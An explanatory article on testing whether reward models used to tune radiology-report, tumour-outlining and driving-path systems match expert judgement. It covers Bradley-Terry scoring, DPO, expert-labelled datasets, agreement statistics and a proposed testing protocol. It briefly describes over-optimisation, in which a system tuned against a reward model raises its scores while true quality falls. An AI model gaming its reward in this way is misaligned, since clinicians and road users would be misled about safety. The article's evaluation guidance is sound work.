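# Testing whether a reward model reflects expert judgement in safety-critical perception

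## What a reward model is and what has to be shown about it

A reward model is a learned function that gives each output of an AI system a single numerical score. Developers fit it to people's preferences, so that preferred outputs score higher, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. This method became standard for chatbots, and in the past few years researchers have applied it to safety-critical perception, meaning systems that turn images or other sensor data into reports, outlines, detections or driving decisions where a mistake can injure someone. The preferences that matter for these systems are those of qualified people, and training uses the reward model's scores in place of their judgement. Anyone who relies on the tuned system therefore needs to know whether the scores reflect what those people would prefer.

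Most of the evidence comes from three tasks. In radiology, a program drafts the report on a chest X-ray. In cancer care, a program outlines a tumour on a scan. In driving, a program uses images from a car's cameras to choose the car's path over the next few seconds. The driving research is mostly about these paths, not object detection alone. A car may take a bad path because the system missed a cyclist, or because it detected the cyclist and planned badly, and a low rating for the path does not identify which error occurred.

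Experts cannot score every output because training produces too many. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, tuned an image-segmentation model for 30,000 steps, with 128 images per step and two sampled outputs per image, which makes about 7.7 million outputs to score. For a chest X-ray model, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, drew four draft reports for each of 80,000 training examples. At one minute per draft, a radiologist would need more than 5,300 hours to grade them, and the paper describes the cost of collecting radiologist preferences at scale as prohibitive. In driving, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, had human ratings for 1,437 paths (three in each of 479 camera frames), while their training run generated at least 64,000 paths.

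### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first use supervised training to teach a model to imitate good examples, such as radiologists' past reports. They then have this model produce two outputs for the same input and ask people which is better.

Researchers ask raters for comparisons because comparisons are easier to give than grades. A rater may not know whether an output deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still be confident about which of two outputs is more accurate (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The same holds for outlines. *Beyond Manual Annotation* (2025) proposes learning from "better or worse" judgements alone, because a clinician can make them readily and does not have to draw the boundary by hand.

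Some datasets collect grades anyway. For the Waymo driving dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used an existing model to generate up to 64 paths for a critical moment, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. Software sorted the paths by type of manoeuvre and selected a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters chose three of these and scored each from 0 to 10.

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It gives each output a score *r* and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

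$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores two drafts of the same chest X-ray report at 1.2 and 0.4. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% probability that a radiologist will prefer the first draft. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scoring function to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. Here it is about 0.37 if the radiologist picked the first draft and about 1.17 if she picked the second.

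The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 therefore give the same 69%, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, notes that adding a constant to every score does not change the predictions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the added amount can even differ from one input to the next. A developer could add 5 to every score for one patient's X-ray and subtract 5 from every score for another's without changing any predicted preference. Comparisons within a case therefore don't justify comparing scores between patients, or a rule such as "release any draft that scores above 1".

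This matters in medicine because the better of two reports can still be dangerous. If both drafts miss a collapsed lung and the radiologist picks the one that at least describes the heart correctly, that draft gets the 1.2. The comparison data doesn't record that both drafts are dangerous. A high score therefore shows that a draft is better than the alternatives people saw, but not that it is safe.

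Absolute ratings can supply the missing threshold. On the scale that Xu and colleagues used, a path needs at least a 6 to count as safe and feasible. But how well that threshold identifies safe paths depends on the scoring rubric. Raters start at 10 and subtract 2 points for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, so a path whose only fault is one safety violation scores 8, which is above the threshold.

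The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one consistent ordering lies behind the choices. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) lists this among its main limitations, since no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. Pooling experts' choices can produce such a circle even when each expert's own ranking is consistent. If three oncologists rank three tumour outlines as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model fits these pooled votes best by giving all three outlines the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

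### Tuning with a separate scorer, or without one

Once developers have a reward model, they use reinforcement learning to train the perception system to produce outputs that score well. In Pinto and colleagues' version, the system samples two outputs for an image and a scorer rates both. The update makes the first output more probable for that image if it scored higher than the second and less probable if it scored lower, with a larger change when the gap between the scores is larger. When the scorer is a Bradley-Terry reward model, neither fitting it nor using it therefore involves a measure of absolute quality.

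Developers usually add a penalty when the system being trained drifts away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the system's outputs close to them. Training too hard against the reward model can raise the scores it gives while the true quality of the outputs falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

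Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to do away with the separate scorer. They showed that when a system has been tuned as well as possible under the drift penalty, its own output probabilities reveal the reward it was tuned on, up to an amount that depends only on the input. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the implied score is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

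where π is the probability the tuned model gives to the output, π_ref is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the system on the comparisons directly. With β at 0.5, for example, a system that has become five times as likely to write draft A relative to draft B as it was at the start has an implied gap of about 0.8, and so the familiar 69%.

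DPO removes the separate reward model from the pipeline, but the score it implies still has to be validated. That score is a prediction of which output experts would prefer, so testers can compute it for new pairs of outputs and compare it with the experts' choices.

### Who decides which output is better

Papers describe quite different training signals as "preferences" or "human-aligned rewards". The signals differ in who made the judgements and what they looked at when making them.

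In the simplest case, experts judge outputs and developers fit the scorer to those judgements. Such expert data exist, but in small amounts. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces a set of 100 chest X-ray cases with two candidate reports each, which three cardiothoracic radiologists rated from 1 (completely wrong or clinically dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference report). The resulting 600 ratings are enough to test a scorer but few for training one. In driving, Rowe and colleagues come close to the simplest case because their reward is based on human ratings, but no rater judges the new paths. A fixed rule gives each new path the score of a nearby rated path and lowers that score as the distance grows, to a minimum of 4 for paths far from all three rated paths.

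Other developers have an AI system supply the labels. In *ReFINE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) took about 8,000 reports by radiologists and had GPT-4 write three altered versions of each, one with up to two errors, one with three or four, and one with five or six. GPT-4 also scored the altered versions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. One radiologist checked 50 of the generated training samples and found that label accuracy ranged from 86% on the description of lesions, a clinical item, to 100% on grammar. Both GPT-4 and the finished reward model compare one text with another without using the X-ray, so an error in the reference report carries over into their scores.

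Hein and colleagues used no reward model and automated the comparison. For each image, they scored four drafts on closeness to the reference report with either GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors, or BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. They then applied DPO to the best and worst drafts. *RRG-DPO*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, also uses no expert comparisons. The preferred output is always the radiologist's own report, and the rejected one is a similar report from the training data whose findings conflict with it.

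Labels can be even more artificial when a fixed rule assigns them. *MedGR²* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2025) trained its reward model on four set grades: 10 for a radiologist's original report, 6 for the same report with synonyms swapped in, 0 after random deletions, and −6 for an irrelevant answer. These grades are not an absolute scale of clinical quality, although they look like one, because swapping synonyms lowers the grade by four points without changing the diagnosis, and no clinician chose that penalty.

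Driving research mixes its sources of labels too. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two paths is better, using 4,564 examples. For 2,626 of them, the researchers assumed that the human driver's path was better, and GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938. Only the test set was labelled by a person, the paper's main author. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their scorer on rule-based measures such as collisions and progress, plus another AI model's rating of legality. Reinforcement learning against this scorer raised one driving system from 85.6 to 86.8 on a standard rule-based score. Most components of that score were also among the training labels, so the result shows that the scorer can replace the rules, but not whether an experienced driver would agree with it.

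The oldest approach uses no learned scorer. Pinto and colleagues used the standard measures for grading vision systems, or close substitutes, as rewards. In object detection, mean average precision, which reflects how well predicted boxes match the labelled objects, rose from 39.2% to 54.3%. They cautioned that such measures might differ significantly from what matters in real use. Fixed metrics remain common in medical imaging. *SDR* (2026) rewards chest X-ray reports by a distance between sets of findings, and *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization* (2025) tunes medical outlines on rankings from a "virtual annotator", a calculation of overlap with a reference outline.

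Cheap labels can be useful, and some may track expert opinion well. But each substitute for expert labels adds a step between the reward model and expert judgement that somebody has to test, and a method's name is a poor guide to how many of these steps it involves.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

When a paper describes a perception system as aligned with experts, it may be making any of three claims:

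1. Agreement: on new cases, the reward model ranks outputs as experts do.
2. Preference: experts prefer the tuned model's outputs to the alternatives.
3. Correctness: the outputs that experts prefer are correct and safe.

To establish agreement, testers need held-out data, which means cases that played no part in training. Ideally, the experts and the hospitals or cities are new too. Experts pick the better output in each pair, and testers count how often the reward model picks the same one. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds calibration, which means that among pairs where the scores predict a 69% preference, experts should choose the favoured output about 69% of the time. Testers also need to measure how often experts agree with one another, because a reward model can hardly be expected to match all of them when they disagree. Song and colleagues report 76% accuracy for their driving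 judge, but only one researcher annotated the data, so the figure does not show how much a second driver would have agreed with him.

Evidence that a reward model agrees with experts does not show that they will prefer the outputs of a model tuned with it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates the question of what reward is learned from a dataset from the question of whether high reward leads to good results. Tuning changes the outputs, and a scorer that ranked the old ones well may rank the new ones badly. A cruder scorer can also produce the better model. Hein and colleagues found that tuning with BERTScore, the cruder of their two scorers, gave better results on a third measure, which checks 14 kinds of finding. The average rose from 47.9 to 54.6, compared with 51.7 for the radiology-specific GREEN.

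However, that third measure is itself automatic. Direct evidence that experts prefer the tuned model would come from a reader study, in which several experts compare its outputs on new cases with those of the untuned model, without knowing which is which. Hein and colleagues had one radiologist mark up reports for three cases, and they say that larger reader studies are still to be done. A rise in the reward score cannot replace a reader study, because the training aims to increase that score.

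Testing whether outputs are correct requires evidence beyond the experts' opinions of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, in preference data generally, people may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Experts can also share a blind spot. In *CRIMSON*, radiologists judged each draft against the reference report, so if the reference had missed a small tumour, a draft that missed it too could still earn a 5. Testers can catch such an error only with independent ground truth, such as a biopsy or a later scan. They also have to count significant errors, those that would change the patient's care, because a preferred draft can still contain one.

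For driving, the corresponding evidence is what happens when the car follows the path. The raters in Xu and colleagues' study had part of this evidence, because they could see in the recording how other road users went on to move. But those road users were responding to the path the car actually took, so the recording cannot show whether a cyclist would have braked for a different path.

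## Collecting expert judgements to test against

To test whether a reward model agrees with experts, a team needs a set of outputs that experts have judged. How the team collects those judgements limits what later tests can show. Researchers have published several such sets for radiology and driving, and the sets differ in nearly every design choice.

The most widely used set for chest X-ray reports is ReXVal, for which six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports, four for each of 50 patient examinations (*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*). RadPref is the set of 100 pairs that came with *CRIMSON*. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released RadEvalExpert, which has error counts for reports by three AI models. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built MetricEval-BodyCT, which covers CT scans of the chest and abdomen, in *RadMatch*.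 In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) ran a reader study in which half of the reports were by radiologists and half by models.

In driving, Song and colleagues collected preferences between pairs of paths for DriveCritic, and Xu and colleagues at Waymo collected scores. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added a much larger set of yes-or-no judgements.

| Dataset | Outputs judged | Where the outputs came from | Judges | Question |
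|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 chest X-ray reports, 4 per study | Other patients' reports | 6 radiologists on every report | How many errors, in six categories? |
| RadPref | 200 chest X-ray reports, in 100 pairs | Model drafts, other patients' reports, edited reports | 3 cardiothoracic radiologists on every report | How good, from 1 to 5? Which errors? |
| RadEvalExpert | 624 chest X-ray reports, 3 per reference report | Three report-writing models | Board-certified radiologists | How many errors, in seven categories? |
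| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 CT reports, 3 per study | Rewritten reference reports with planted errors | 2 of 4 radiologists on each report | Which errors? How do the three rank? |
| RadRef reader study | 200 chest X-ray reports, 2 per study | One radiologist's report and one model's report | 2 radiologists on every report | Which false findings and omissions? |
| DriveCritic test set | 1,166 pairs of paths | A human driver's path and one from a fixed library | 1 person, the paper's main author | Which path is better? |
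| DriveJudge | 33,577 two-second clips | Human driving | Human annotators | Is the driving reasonable? |
| Waymo ratings | 3 paths per scene (1,437 public ratings) | A model's suggested paths | Trained raters | How good, from 0 to 10? |

### Who judges, and how many of them

The radiology datasets usually require board-certified raters. RadPref goes further and uses specialists in chest imaging, which makes sense when raters have to judge how dangerous a chest finding is. But if general radiologists will use the finished tool, some of them should probably be on the panel, because specialists may care about details that don't affect a generalist's work.

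The driving datasets define expertise more loosely. Song and colleagues consider their annotator an expert because the annotator has researched autonomous driving for more than five years. That experience is in building driving systems, and it may not make someone a better judge of a tight overtaking manoeuvre than a driving examiner, for example. They used one annotator to keep the labelling criteria consistent, so that person's taste may influence every label.

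For a fixed number of readings, having more judges per report means covering fewer reports. Corbière and colleagues collected 600 readings by having two radiologists read each of 300 reports. The same effort would have covered 600 reports once, or 100 reports six times. More judges per report give a steadier label and show how far experts differ, while more reports bring in more kinds of patient and more rare findings. ReXVal has six radiologists but only 50 patients, and its four reports on each X-ray are not independent. For that reason, Schwartz and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole studies instead of single reports.

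Judges can also work alone or together. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* contains annotations by two radiologists on 100 reports, and *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes those labels as the pair's consensus. Discussion can catch slips, but a consensus label doesn't show where the judges first disagreed, so a team should record each judge's answer before any discussion.

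### What to ask

A reward model usually learns from comparisons, so the most direct question to ask experts is which of two outputs is better. Song and colleagues asked it because they found no widely accepted rubric for grading trade-offs such as drifting slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle. But a comparison does not show whether either output is acceptable.

Ratings measure each report's quality on an absolute scale, and RadPref describes what each grade means. A 2 means major errors, with most key findings missing or false. A 3 means a partly correct report with some significant errors, and a 4 means only minor or negligible ones. The researchers treat the difference between two reports' ratings as the preference, so equal ratings produce a tie. The scale also mixes accuracy with danger. For example, a report might describe nine findings correctly but miss a tension pneumothorax,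 a life-threatening build-up of air around the lung. It would fit the description of a 3, but also that of a 1, which covers reports that are "clinically dangerous".

Waymo's raters deduct 2 points for serious faults and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, and they may deduct more when a path has several faults at once. The Waymo paper lists these deductions, although Song and colleagues complain that the scores have no public rubric and that nobody knows what separates a 7 from an 8. Their complaint is still partly justified, because a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress gets the same 8 as a path with one safety violation.

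Counting errors gives developers much more detail. ReXVal's six categories are:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference report does not make
- a failure to mention a change since an earlier scan

The radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category. RadEvalExpert adds a seventh category for unclear writing.

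Error counts do not show which report an expert would prefer. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) points out that RadEvalExpert has no overall score for each report, and adding up the errors does not supply one. As *CRIMSON* notes, experts do not give all errors equal weight, and a radiologist may prefer a report with two modest errors to one that misses a collapsed lung. Longer texts also have more room for errors. For *RaTEScore* (2024), which covers 49 groupings of scan type and body part, annotators therefore recorded how many errors each sentence could have contained, as well as how many it did.

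Corbière and colleagues asked radiologists for both error counts and an overall judgement. The radiologists logged each error with its category, significance and line in the report. They then ranked the three reports for each study twice, once by fidelity to the reference and once by how well the report's summary answered the question that prompted the scan.

Sun and colleagues asked annotators, "Does the driving behavior follow reasonable driving practices under the current scene context?" Annotators answered yes or no and gave a short written reason. Their answers separate reasonable driving from unreasonable driving, which comparisons alone cannot do, but they cannot rank two reasonable manoeuvres or show how bad an unreasonable one is. The number of clips also overstates the number of human decisions, because annotators labelled 10,732 longer segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577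 two-second clips, or about three per segment.

The best way to test a reward model is probably to ask experts two of these questions together. The comparison tests the ranking the model has learned, and a yes-or-no question about each output shows whether the preferred one was good enough to use.

### What the judges see

In ReXVal, RadPref, RadEvalExpert and MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists compared each report with a reference report, so they didn't have to interpret the scan afresh. This method suits tests of scorers that also work only from text. But raters must treat the reference as the truth, so they miss any omission that both reports share. Corbière and colleagues also warn that a claim absent from the reference can be a real finding that the first radiologist left out. If the reference omits a tumour, a rater could overlook the same omission in one draft and mark down another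 draft for reporting the tumour.

The RadRef reader study avoids this problem. The two readers marked false findings and omissions in both the original radiologist's report and the model's, so the original could not serve as the answer key. This kind of study can catch an omission that both reports share if the readers notice the missing finding.

Judges also need to know the patient's age and the reason for the scan. *CRIMSON* gives the example of calcium in the wall of the aorta, which is expected at 75 but may call for action at 25. Corbière and colleagues describe a scan that a doctor orders to look for a blood clot in the lungs. A report that leaves out "no pulmonary embolism" doesn't answer the doctor's question, though the same omission might not matter on another scan.

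Waymo's raters may have had too much information, because they knew what other road users did next, whereas a driver has to act without knowing this. If a child on the pavement stays there, passing fast and close looks harmless in hindsight, though a careful driver would have slowed down. A team could separate judgements made with and without hindsight by asking for one rating when the footage reaches the moment of decision and another after the rater has watched the rest.

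### Where the candidates come from

Experts should judge outputs that resemble those the reward model will score. ReXVal meets this condition only partly. Schwartz and colleagues explain that its candidate reports are real reports about other patients, although its documentation describes them as automatically generated. For each study, the dataset's creators retrieved four reports, each of which scored highly against the reference on a different automatic metric. All four are therefore written by radiologists and resemble the reference in some respect. Results on ReXVal cannot show how a scorer handles faults peculiar to text generators, such as repeating a sentence several times.

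Some reports in RadPref are drafts by MedGemma, a medical AI model, and some are other patients' reports, chosen at random or for their similarity to the reference. In the rest, a language model edited, added or removed findings. This variety helps to expose gross failures in a scorer, but tuning depends mostly on telling two careful drafts apart, which is much harder than telling a careful draft from a random patient's report.

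Planting errors gives researchers more control. For MetricEval-BodyCT, a language model rewrote each reference report three times in a single style and added between zero and seven errors to each version. Because the versions for each study share a style and length, the radiologists have to choose between them on content. The researchers also know how many errors were planted. On average, the radiologists logged 70 to 84% of that number.

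The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists logged 1,582 errors over the 600 readings and rated only 29% of them as significant. Some of the logged errors may not have been planted, but 29% is about 460 errors, far too few for the radiologists to have considered most of the planted errors significant.

Corbière and colleagues therefore use the radiologists' annotations as the ground truth rather than their own plan. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) similarly uses the 2,708 corrupted reports in ReXErr, a set of synthetic errors, only to test whether a metric can tell them from clean ones. It does not use the error counts as a target, because no radiologist assigned them. The finding also casts doubt on reward models trained on planted errors, such as ReFINE, which was trained on reports that GPT-4 had altered and scored. If experts would consider most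 of the alterations unimportant, the reward model has learned to penalize the wrong things.

Real model outputs avoid this problem but have others. RadEvalExpert's reports come from three models, and newer systems may make different mistakes. In the RadRef study, each X-ray has one report by a radiologist and one by a report-writing model, either MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad. Every comparison on the same image is therefore between a person and a model, so the study doesn't test whether a scorer can choose between two drafts from the same model, as it must during tuning.

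The driving sets also have gaps. Song and colleagues looked for scenes in which the human driver lost marks on a standard rule-based score for leaving the lane or making slow progress. They paired the driver's path with one from a fixed library. Both paths had perfect marks on the score's other components, including collisions and traffic lights, so a scorer could do well on these pairs without being able to recognise a dangerous path. In DriveJudge, 15.3% of the clips show failures, but these are failures by human drivers, and a planning model may produce paths that no human would drive.

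In each Waymo scene, at least one of the three rated paths had to be appropriate, so the ratings cannot show how a scorer behaves when every option is bad. Using the ratings to score a new path is also limited because the scoring rule compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a new path counts as matching a rated one at 3 seconds if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. At 5 seconds, the margins grow to 1.8 and 7.2 metres. A new path can therefore receive the same perfect 10 as a rated path even if it runs most of a metre closer to a cyclist.

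### Blinding, order and unclear cases

Judges should not know anything about an output's origin that could sway them. Corbière and colleagues hid the planted errors from their radiologists, and Schwartz and colleagues hid the automatic metrics' scores. Song and colleagues randomly labelled the paths in each pair A or B, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not favour human drivers. But their annotator was the paper's main author and presumably knew how the team had built the pairs.

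Hiding who or what produced a report is harder. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues' study, the radiologist's report opens with headings for history and technique, while the model's is a single block of findings. Readers who see reports in that form can guess which is which. Putting all the candidates into one layout removes that clue. Rewriting them in one style, as Corbière and colleagues did, removes more clues but can change the meaning, so somebody has to check the rewritten text.

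Some pairs have no clear winner, and researchers often discard them. Song and colleagues dropped pairs too ambiguous to judge and refined their labelling guideline as they went. Sun and colleagues later removed more of the DriveCritic pairs, leaving 862. In many of the unclear pairs, both paths were safe and differed only in detail, such as creeping forward instead of standing still. RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases in *CRIMSON*, contains only cases on which three radiologists agreed.

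Discarding unclear pairs reduces the label noise caused by forcing experts to choose between equally good outputs, but the test then measures only how often the scorer agrees with experts when the answer is easy. Suppose that 304 of 1,166 pairs are unclear, and that a scorer matches the experts on 90% of the clear pairs and half of the unclear ones. Discarding the unclear pairs raises its score from 80% to 90%, even though the scorer has not improved. Scores do not always rise this way. The DriveCritic model scored about 76% in both papers, before and after the second round of removals.

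A better option is to let judges answer "no difference" and keep the pairs they give that answer for. In RadJudge, when the radiologists consider two reports clinically indistinguishable, a metric passes only if its scores for them differ by no more than 0.01. Reward models use different scales, so a team would have to set its own margin before looking at the results.

### A protocol

A team could test a reward model for chest X-ray reports as follows. Most of the steps also apply to driving, with footage in place of scans.

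1. Decide whose judgement the system has to satisfy. Recruit at least three people from that group who had no part in building the system or the reward model.
2. Choose cases from patients, and ideally hospitals, that played no part in training. Include extra cases with dangerous findings, and record how many were added.
3. Generate at least two drafts per case with the system that the reward model will tune. Use planted errors only to check the judges' attention, and analyse those cases separately.
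4. Put all drafts into the same layout. Hide their source and scores, and randomise both the order of the cases and the position of the drafts.
5. Show the judges the image, any earlier scans, the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Bring out the reference report only after they have answered, and record any change of mind.
6. Ask which draft is better, with "no difference" as a possible answer. Then ask whether each draft contains an error that would change the patient's care, and where it is.
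7. Have at least two judges assess every case independently. Show each judge some cases a second time, weeks later and without warning, to see how consistent they are.
8. Save the original answers before the judges discuss any disagreement. Keep the unclear cases, and report results both with and without them.

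## Measuring how far experts agree with each other

A reward model's rate of agreement with an expert means little without a measure of inter-expert agreement, which is how often, or how closely, two experts judge the same outputs alike. For example, a reward model and a radiologist might prefer the same report in 75% of pairs. If two radiologists agree on 95% of those pairs, the reward model is missing something that radiologists can see. If they agree on only 74%, the reward model may already be as good a judge as either of them.

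### Choosing a statistic

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two experts give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each expert uses each answer, then

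$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is suited to cases where two experts sort every output into the same few categories, such as "usable" and "not usable".

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of experts and with missing ratings, so it would suit the body CT set of Corbière and colleagues, in which two of four radiologists read each report. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between experts on the same output and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among outputs. The team calculating alpha chooses how to measure disagreement, and can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) calculated alpha for a panel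 of human readers, then put GPT-4o in one reader's place and measured how much the agreement changed. This method would also work for reward models.

For numerical ratings and error counts, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{experts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

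The second term in the denominator covers experts who are consistently strict or lenient, and the third covers everything else.

Kendall's tau-b compares rankings. It takes every pair of outputs and counts the pairs that two experts put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). With *T*₁ and *T*₂ for the pairs that only the first or only the second expert ties,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}$$

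Without ties, a tau-b of 0.40 means that the experts order 70% of pairs the same way. Tau-b suits reward models, which learn to rank, but it ignores how strict each expert is. If one radiologist logs exactly one more error than her colleague on every report, their tau-b is 1, while the ICC falls below 1.

All of these statistics also depend on which outputs the experts judge. Suppose the experts' inconsistency adds a variance of 1 to their scores. If the outputs differ widely in quality, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80. If the outputs are all similar, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.33 with the same experts. A team should therefore measure agreement on the kind of outputs that tuning will produce, which are often close in quality.

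### When one answer is rare

Safety judgements are often lopsided because most drafts contain no dangerous error. Suppose two radiologists sort 100 drafts into "usable" and "dangerous" and agree on 86 of them. If each calls half the drafts dangerous, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If each calls only 10 drafts dangerous, chance would produce 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.22.

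The low figure is fair because, with the 14 disagreements split evenly, the radiologists both flag only three drafts, and each flags seven that the other passes. Anyone relying on them to catch dangerous drafts would want to know this, and the 86% agreement rate doesn't show it.

Real data show the same effect. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists at one hospital agreed on whether a report contained an error in 97.93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.783. Readers in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* agreed less often, on 94.83% of X-rays, but their kappa was higher, at about 0.90. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 90% in the first case and 50% in the second.

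A team can avoid the problem by also reporting agreement separately for flags and passes. Positive agreement is twice the number of outputs that both experts flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both experts. The two senior radiologists had a positive agreement of 79.35%, and their agreement on passes was 98.91%. In the example with 100 drafts, positive agreement is only 30%.

### The ceiling on a scorer's agreement

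Experts make mistakes, which limits how well even a perfect reward model can score against them. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each radiologist picks it 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two radiologists then agree on 74.5% of pairs: both are right on 72.25% and both are wrong on 2.25%. A perfect reward model, which always picks the better report, agrees with one radiologist on 85% of pairs. It agrees with the majority of three radiologists on 93.9% of pairs, because that is how often at least two of them are right, and with the majority of five on 97.3%.

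A scorer can exceed the level of inter-expert agreement and still be flawed, though that level is often mistaken for this ceiling. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the agreement between radiologists as an upper bound for its scorer. In the example, a scorer that agreed with a single radiologist on 80% of pairs would exceed the 74.5% agreement between two radiologists, but it would still pick the worse report about 7% of the time.

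Majority votes can mislead in the opposite direction, by favouring experts whose own votes are counted. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time agrees with a majority of three on about 87% of pairs if her own vote is one of the three. An equally accurate scorer without a vote agrees on about 81%. To be fair to the scorer, testers should compare each expert with a panel that leaves her out.

All these figures assume that experts make their mistakes independently. That is optimistic, since radiologists have similar training and are looking at the same image. Suppose 10% of images mislead every radiologist, while each radiologist is still right 85% of the time overall. Two radiologists then agree on 90.6% of pairs, up from 74.5%, although neither has become more accurate. The perfect scorer's agreement with the majority of three falls from 93.9% to 89.2%, and it can't exceed 90% however many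 radiologists vote.

A scorer that has learned the radiologists' shared mistake, but is otherwise perfect, agrees with their majority on 99.2% of pairs, ten percentage points more than a scorer that is always right. High agreement between experts therefore cannot show that they are accurate. A team that observes 74.5% agreement can infer 85% accuracy only if it has reason to think the experts' mistakes are independent.

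### Measured agreement on reports

Corbière and colleagues calculated agreement for their own CT reports and for RadPref. The table also includes the ReXVal figure from Ostmeier and colleagues and a figure from the reader study by Schwartz and colleagues.

| Reports | What the radiologists judged | Tau-b between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (RadPref) | Number of errors | 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray (ReXVal) | Number of errors | 0.81 |
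| Chest X-ray (RadPref) | Number of significant errors | 0.77 |
| Body CT | Number of errors | 0.69 |
| Body CT | Ranking by how well the summary answers the clinical question | 0.67 |
| Body CT | Ranking by fidelity to the reference report | 0.65 |
| Body CT | Number of significant errors | 0.40 |
| Chest X-ray (RadRef study) | Which of two reports has more omissions | 0.386 |

Later papers tend to quote the 0.81 for ReXVal, which probably overstates how well the experts agree. It applies to the total number of errors in a report. Ostmeier and colleagues also give much lower ranges, 0.41 to 0.60 in one passage and 0.48 to 0.64 in another, citing a chart of finer-grained counts for both. The 0.81 also pools reports about different patients. Schwartz and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.546 between the length of a ReXVal report and the number of errors radiologists logged in it. Two radiologists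 can therefore agree quite well just by finding more errors in longer reports, which doesn't help in choosing between two drafts for the same patient.

For body CT, the radiologists agreed much more on how many errors a report had (0.69) than on how many were significant (0.40). Corbière and colleagues conclude that radiologists disagree more about which errors matter than about which exist. Part of the gap may arise because the radiologists logged fewer than one significant error per reading on average, so a single difference of opinion is enough to change the order of two reports. The low agreement on significant errors is still a problem for safety testing, because those are the errors that can hurt a patient.

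The same radiologists agreed fairly well (0.65) when they ranked three whole reports by fidelity. This supports asking experts for comparisons, although the ranking task was easier than judging outputs during tuning. The three reports contained different numbers of planted errors, while two drafts from one tuned model may differ by a single phrase.

Agreement also varies by type of error. In body CT, it was 0.82 for invented findings and for wrong measurements, 0.66 for missed findings, and 0.58 for wrong severity. Agreement on wrong comparisons with earlier scans was 0.42, but so few studies had these errors that the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.69.

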